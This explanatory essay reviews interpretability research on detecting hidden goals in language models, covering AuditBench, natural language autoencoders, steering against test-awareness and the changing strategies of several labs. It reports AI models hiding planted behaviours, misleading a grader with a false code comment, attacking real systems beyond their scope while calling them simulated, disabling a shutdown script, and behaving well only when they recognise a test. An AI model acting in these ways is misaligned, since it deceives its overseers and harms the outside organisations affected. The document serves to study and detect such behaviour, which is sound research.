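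The method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes. In *Circuit Tracing*, the best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model agreed with the original on the most likely next token only about half the time. Nobody can interpret the corrections that make the numbers match on a given prompt. Because the method copies the attention pattern, its graphs don't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. The 2022 circuit in GPT-2 Small, by contrast, covered attention heads but left out the neuron layers. Each graph also covers only one prompt, while a claim about a goal concerns what a model does across many.

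### A larger test with AuditBench

One model organism and four teams were too few to establish which methods work best. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some resemble goals, such as a secret loyalty, while others are habits, such as flattery. The team taught each behaviour through either sample conversations or documents describing it, and used two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing.

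An AI agent did the auditing, making 16 attempts per model with each of 13 sets of tools. An attempt succeeded if any of the agent's guesses, up to ten, captured the model's hidden behaviour. With conversation alone, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time. The best tools, which raised this above 50%, were black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. A helper model wrote many varied prompts, such as ones that made the target model write messages as if it were the user. One target praised the work of Anthropic researchers but treated everyone else normally. When asked to play the user, it sometimes introduced itself as an Anthropic researcher, which gave the agent the clue it needed.

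White-box methods, which look at a model's internals, helped mainly on the easier targets. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, worked best. They beat plain conversation for 8 of the 14 behaviours when the target model had learned the behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training against confessing. For hidden opposition to AI regulation, they raised the success rate from 0% to 88%. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped only occasionally.

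Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce the right evidence without improving the audit. Agents often stopped using a good tool after five to ten attempts, followed false leads, or saw the hidden behaviour and took it for an ordinary quirk. The white-box results may therefore be weak partly because of how the agents investigated. Even so, the results support Segerie's expectation in 2023 that prompting would usually work better than looking inside a model, at least for models that can still be prompted into revealing their hidden behaviour. The Llama copy of the auditing-game model resisted that kind of prompting almost completely. Successes on AuditBench reach the second step, and for many of the 14 behaviours the agent recovers a habit rather than a goal.

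### Translating activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced a method that replaces the SAE's dictionary with ordinary language. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) contains two networks that start as copies of the model under study. The first writes a short description of an activation, and the second is trained to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. As with an SAE, training lowers the squared error of the reconstruction, so a description scores well if it carries enough information to recover the activation. The objective doesn't require the description to be readable or true. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. After this step, the reconstructions captured 30–40% of the variance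 in the original activations, and further training raised this to 60–80%.

The researchers tested NLAs on the original auditing-game model, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. The auditor had to discover that the model was exploiting known errors in reward models. Noqta, a technology website, reported that agents with NLAs succeeded 12–15% of the time, compared with under 3% for the baselines.

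How much an NLA helped depended on what training data the auditor could search:

- **No training data:** agents with NLAs sometimes found the cause, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. SAEs did not help.
- **All the training data:** NLAs improved the success rate, and SAEs again did not.
- **Only the collection containing the invented documents:** searching it worked well, and NLAs added nothing.

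Agents did worse with all the data than with that one collection because they expected the cause to be in the later stages of training and searched there first.

The result without training data is a stronger example of the second step than the 2025 audit, because the auditor had no documents to find and the NLA's own training text contained none. But the NLA began as a copy of a model that had learned from those documents, and its descriptions sometimes mentioned the Oxford study. An NLA may do worse with a goal that no text ever stated. The result also depended on the choice of layer. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual errors but not reward models. The researchers thought an earlier marking scheme undervalued evidence from a model's internals, so they adjusted it to give credit for such evidence and settled on the final version before grading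 all the runs.

NLAs also produce false descriptions. One description quoted an introduction to a poem that was not in the prompt. False claims about the text were common and did not become rarer with training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They could check this only for claims about the text, which can be compared with the prompt, because there is no similar record for checking a claim that a model was planning to deceive someone.

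Researchers can deal with this by treating a description as a hypothesis and testing it by other means. In one case, they rigged Claude Opus 4.6's calculator to return 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions referred to deception only as the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

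### Behaviour that nobody planted

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language long before the reply began. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and then found such examples, which confirmed the explanation independently of the NLA. The NLA had helped explain a behaviour that nobody had planted, but the cause was faulty data, not a goal.

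Another case was more relevant to the concern about models' goals. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros, a type of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its code claiming that it had not. The NLA descriptions referred to a grader and to misleading it, but the model's written output mentioned neither. Anyone reading the code could see that the claim was false, but the NLA descriptions added a possible motive, which auditors want to know but cannot check directly.

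More serious behaviour followed in 2026, when Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that the tests had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the tests connected. The most worrying case in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, involved Claude Mythos 5. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated while taking actions that affected real organisations.

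Most of the evidence that this reasoning was biased came from the model's behaviour. When investigators showed the evidence piece by piece to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified its surroundings as real in only about 1% of its actions. Stronger signs that its surroundings were real changed what it wrote, but generally did not change what it did until a message stated outright that the target was real.

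Two tools gave some hints about whether Mythos 5's statements matched its internal state. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model described its surroundings as simulated, NLA descriptions suggested that the surroundings were real, although the nearby text expressed no doubt. The second tool compared activations with those that typically come before particular words. It found signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences about a simulation and at 8.2% in similar sentences.

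Anthropic also found NLA descriptions of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 told investigators that its actions were harmless. The NLA may simply have described the text, since a model arguing that its surroundings are simulated is, in a sense, building a justification. The investigators had a better comparison for another model. They found such descriptions in 10 of 210 answers in which that model said it would not attack a real target but carried on with the task, and no reliable sign of them in answers where it accepted that the target was real and stopped.

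Anthropic said the results from Mythos 5's internals were inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggested a mismatch. Throughout the investigation, it trusted the models' written reasoning and answers to questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. Anthropic attempted the third step, discovering an unknown goal, but did not achieve it. It did find biased reasoning and a reckless drive to finish the assigned task, mainly from what the models wrote and did.

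A separate incident led to a similar behavioural finding. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 test runs at the UK's AI Security Institute, affecting real people and organisations. Researchers at the institute recreated the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked even in cases where it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

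Interpretability tools had given some warning before these assessments. In its safety report on Mythos 5, Anthropic noted that the model sometimes took reckless actions for a user's benefit, and that interpretability indicated the model was aware these actions were transgressive. But Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audit had given it no warning of misalignment this severe. Its investigators found no sign in the incidents that the model had goals beyond its assigned tasks. This gives some reassurance about those runs but falls well short of the fourth step, which is showing that no bad goal is present.

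## Why did leading teams change course, and who disagreed?

In the spring of 2025, two prominent figures in the field published very different expectations of interpretability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was optimistic. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April, he hoped for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would be highly likely to reveal a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix any problems, then scan it again. He thought behavioural tests could not replace these scans, and compared questioning a model about deception to asking people whether they are terrorists.

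### Amodei's target for 2027

Amodei said he would bet strongly on such a scan within five to ten years. But he thought AI systems equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, too soon for the scan to be ready. Anthropic therefore aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei asked other companies to invest more in interpretability. He also supported limits on chip exports to China, partly because a lead of a year or two over China might give interpretability time to mature.

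His confidence rested on recent work with sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, and on the hidden-objective audit, in which some of the successful teams had used interpretability tools. But Anthropic had found only about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. Researchers had traced a small number of circuits by hand, and he expected there to be millions.

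Anthropic later adopted a more modest aim with an earlier deadline. As part of a goal set in February 2026, it wanted interpretability to add "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" to its alignment assessments by 1 October (*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, 2026). It had high confidence in the rest of the goal but only moderate confidence in this part, and warned that applying the techniques to a new model might take longer than the time available before release. On 19 October it retired the whole goal "in its current form". It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all its recent system cards, the safety reports published with new models, included interpretability evidence. It did not say whether that evidence had revealed anything the behavioural tests had missed.

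Anthropic (2026) lists no current goals for interpretability, although the company plans to publish more about its alignment goals. The October update doesn't mention the 2027 target either. Anthropic would have to improve quickly to meet that target, since its audit before the release of Claude Mythos 5 gave no warning of how badly the model would behave in cybersecurity tests.

### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

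Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* in May 2025. In 2022 he had argued that even a deceptive model with flawless outputs might be easy to catch from its internals. He now thought the methods made too many errors to depend on. Researchers also struggle to measure how large those errors are, because they have no independent record of what a model is really computing.

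The hardest part of the problem is showing that a model is not deceptive. Nanda asked whether ruling out deception would require understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model. One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything hidden in the rest. Others replied that existing explanations cover more like 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models they try to explain. A 99.9% accurate SAE reconstruction of an activation also doesn't mean that researchers understand 99.9% of it, because the exact values of the SAE's features may carry information that nobody has interpreted.

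Nanda was still optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". Henry (2026) quotes this line in *Whatever the Odds* and draws the same distinction between finding a problem and ruling one out. Nanda did not expect any current research, in interpretability or elsewhere, to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence. He recommended combining several imperfect defences, including interpretability, and thought its value for earlier systems justified the investment.

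Amodei and Nanda could both be right about a tool that catches most problems in most models, but they differ over how much confidence a clean scan justifies. Suppose a scan detects 80% of ordinary faults in tests. Researchers could infer little from that figure about how well the scan catches models that conceal their aims, because they have no collection of naturally deceptive models to test it on. Amodei's essay describes the scan he wants without explaining how anyone would establish that it catches deceptive models.

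Among the other layers, Nanda's post put considerable weight on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. One commenter objected from the opposite direction that this might well fail on the systems that matter most, because they could reason internally in ways nobody can observe.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic approach

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had changed its strategy over the past year. The team had moved away from reverse engineering whole networks and towards pragmatic interpretability, which uses whatever method works on a safety problem and accepts partial understanding.

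The team changed course partly because it was disappointed by how little progress ambitious work, including its own, had made. It also listed obstacles that it did not expect to disappear soon. SAEs still leave large errors, and backup parts, like the backup heads in GPT-2 Small, still make experiments hard to interpret. Newer models also work through long chains of thought and many rounds of tool use, so explaining how a model picks its next word covers only a small part of what it does.

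The other reason was that models had become more interesting to study. Early language models did not scheme, exploit flaws in their training or detect that they were being tested, but newer ones show at least hints of all three. Researchers can now study such behaviour directly or deliberately train a model to show it, whereas previously they could only prepare for it.

Nanda and colleagues thought they had fooled themselves in 2024 by using the wrong measure of progress. They had worked on making SAEs rebuild activations more accurately with fewer features, but nobody could say what a somewhat smaller error would allow people to do. They learned much more from trying SAEs on practical problems, such as detecting harmful requests, where a linear probe outperformed them. They now recommend choosing a distant aim first, then a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for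 that aim. They suggest an auditing game like Anthropic's as the proxy for identifying hidden goals in powerful future systems.

A proxy can also mislead. For example, they say, a lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" would do well on a benchmark full of such thoughts but miss strategic deception. They worry that models built for an experiment may have quirks that real ones lack, so they ask for a stronger justification for studying such models. This concern applies to their own suggested proxy for hidden goals.

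Nanda and colleagues advise teams that have a task to start with the simplest methods, including ones that never look inside the model. They did this when they investigated why models sometimes resist being shut down. In their test, a model solved mathematics problems in a computer terminal and learned that it would be shut down if it asked for the next one. It sometimes prevented this by disabling a script, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. To explain this behaviour, which could look like a goal of self-preservation, the researchers read the chain of thought of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's models. They found that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied.

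That is good evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation in that setting, and the team got it by reading and rewriting text. It would be weaker evidence about a model that recognised the test and hid its reasons. Nanda and colleagues say they no longer think white-box methods are inherently more rigorous than black-box ones.

They think the next researcher to enter the field is more likely to have an impact by working on safety tasks with current models. They don't claim that ambitious work is useless or should stop, and they can't rule out that it will succeed with more time. They also concede that much of what they propose is not mechanistic interpretability.

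### What steering revealed about Claude Sonnet 4.5

Their main example came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them.

A team led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic responded with steering vectors. The most effective one came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and roughly represents "this is a test". When the team subtracted this vector from Sonnet's activations during the alignment tests, the model became less aware of being tested, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple method, despite years of work on them.

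This was a success for interpretability researchers, because the tests had stopped working and nobody had an easy way to make them more realistic. It also fits Nanda's idea of layers, since a white-box method repaired a black-box test. But the 8% still measures behaviour, since it is how often Sonnet did something misaligned in a set of scenarios. The vector represents the model's view of its situation, not its goals. Sonnet might have had a lasting aim that it concealed during tests, or it might have followed its instructions less carefully when nothing seemed to be at stake.

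There is also some doubt about what the steering did. Subtracting a direction can have side effects, and Nanda and colleagues say a core difficulty is checking that a change in behaviour comes from lower awareness of the test. Several other vectors completely stopped Sonnet from writing that it was being tested, but did not make it blackmail anyone in the scenarios where the successful vector did. What the model writes about a test therefore does not reliably show whether the steering has worked, and the final rate depends on which vector the researchers trust. The researchers had located a concept and shown that it affects behaviour, which is the first step on the four-step scale.

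### Gao's case for full understanding

Within days of DeepMind's announcement, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao defended the older programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), writing in a personal capacity that it was far from dead.

Gao gave two reasons for wanting full understanding. The first was that some explanations, such as whether or not a model is scheming, are very hard to distinguish by behaviour alone. He compared outside tests to debugging a program by making it print messages, each of which gives a small and possibly misleading clue. A proper debugger shows the programmer several wrong assumptions at once. The second reason was that future systems will differ from today's. People who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will fail than people who have only seen it work, who are like someone fixing software by switching settings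 on and off until the problem goes away.

His main evidence was *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which he and colleagues at OpenAI had published in November 2025. In an ordinary language model, most neurons connect to many others. The OpenAI team trained new models with nearly all the weights forced to zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then picked a simple task and removed every part of the model that was not needed for it.

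One task was to close a piece of text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit that remained, one neuron responds to any quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type to the end of the text, where the model produces the closing mark.

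Gao compared such circuits with the 2022 circuit for indirect objects, which has 26 attention heads of 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in all. The new circuits explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also passed a slightly stricter test, in which the model could still do the task after the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value over the whole range of training text. The earlier team had taken averages only over text from the task.

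Gao acknowledged that the comparison is not entirely fair, because his team built models to be easy to interpret, while the 2022 team studied one that already existed. Sparse models also need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao does not expect the method to scale to the most advanced models. He hopes for a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, which might reveal patterns that help with the next model. Even in the sparse models, a randomly chosen neuron is much harder to understand than those in the published circuits.

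Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the development of AI, asked whether the work could scale to circuits for high-level goals. Computing power is one obstacle. Another is that the team isolated each circuit by choosing a task and removing whatever the task did not require. A goal could influence thousands of tasks, and someone looking for an unknown goal would not know which tasks to choose.

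Gao agreed with DeepMind that a field needs ways to measure its progress, and argued that ambitious interpretability work has them. For example, researchers can replace a model's activations with what their explanation predicts and measure how much worse the model performs. He admitted that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures devised so far. He sees this as room for improvement, though a sceptic could say it sums up why DeepMind was disappointed.

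### Is full understanding possible, and should researchers plan for impact?

A reader of Gao's essay thought the goal was unattainable however good the tools became, because models absorb more of the world's detail than any human can hold. Gao might answer that a person only needs to be able to look up any particular point, given enough time. But to be certain of the answer, that person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it, which again requires understanding all the detail. The alternative is a strong argument that falls short of certainty. The reader had once been more hopeful about finding such arguments, but backup components and attention heads that push against the right answer had made this hard in practice. The reader saw little difference between settling for such arguments and doing pragmatic work, but still wanted most of the ambitious projects to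 continue because they might outlast today's models.

Another reader defended them, arguing that there is a limit to what pragmatic methods can achieve because training favours models that evade the tools used on them, a point Nanda had made in 2022. A deeper understanding might instead let developers correct the cause of a problem. This reader was less discouraged by the limited results so far because they thought the research could become useful after ten years and a great deal of help from AI.

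*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes another ambitious programme, at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. Its researchers hope to follow the structure a model develops during training and use it to calculate how often the model would fail catastrophically, without observing a failure. A formal calculation would hold detail that no human can, which weakens the first reader's objection. The programme also aims directly at the fourth step, showing that no bad goal is present, or at least that a bad outcome is very unlikely. Winer presents the full process as a hope, and much of the mathematics it needs is unfinished.

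Richard Ngo, who had defended interpretability as basic science in 2023, objected to how DeepMind was choosing its projects. He thought that asking how each project would make AI safer, and wanting results within ten years, steers people away from the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories in advance. A reply under the post argued that most progress in the world comes from smaller steps, and that many people in AI safety sincerely expect such steps to reduce the risk a great deal. Ngo then clarified that his harshest criticism was aimed at other parts of the field. DeepMind's plan leaves some room for curiosity, but the team tries to get a sign within two weeks that an idea is working, and expects the researcher to test it on an objective task afterwards.

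Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, welcomed the announcement but thought the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. He had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine learning safety, and he blamed interpretability's long dominance partly on too much deference to Chris Olah. Some critics, including Charbel-Raphaël Segerie in 2023, did give good reasons for doubt early on. It is harder to argue that the specific failures were obvious, because DeepMind's team had a plausible reason to expect SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar data and learned that they didn't by testing them.

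### Anthropic's change of direction in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team, which had done more than any other to promote the ambitious programme, announced its own change of course on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had historically aimed to understand neural networks fully, but over the past year had turned towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misalignment that models do not express in words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic research into how models think and generalise.

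One of Lindsey's reasons is that models are revealing less of their reasoning in writing. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had released in November, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, people who read only what a model writes will miss more of its thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already found an example during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Using natural language autoencoders, they found that the model sometimes appeared to believe it was being tested but didn't mention it.

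Lindsey also points to the growing number of real incidents. After Claude models attacked outside systems, Anthropic needed to explain, including to the public, what the models had been "thinking" and what had influenced their decisions. The team has worked hard on these investigations, but their firmest conclusions came from what the models wrote and did.

Both teams changed course partly because models had begun to do things worth investigating, and both now accept partial understanding in exchange for earlier results. DeepMind put more emphasis on the failures of the ambitious programme, while Lindsey puts more on urgent work. In 2025, DeepMind found models' chains of thought so informative that it recommended reading them before trying more complicated tools, and reading them was enough for the shutdown investigation. A year later, Lindsey treats the fact that they have become less informative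 as a reason to improve tools for examining models' internals.
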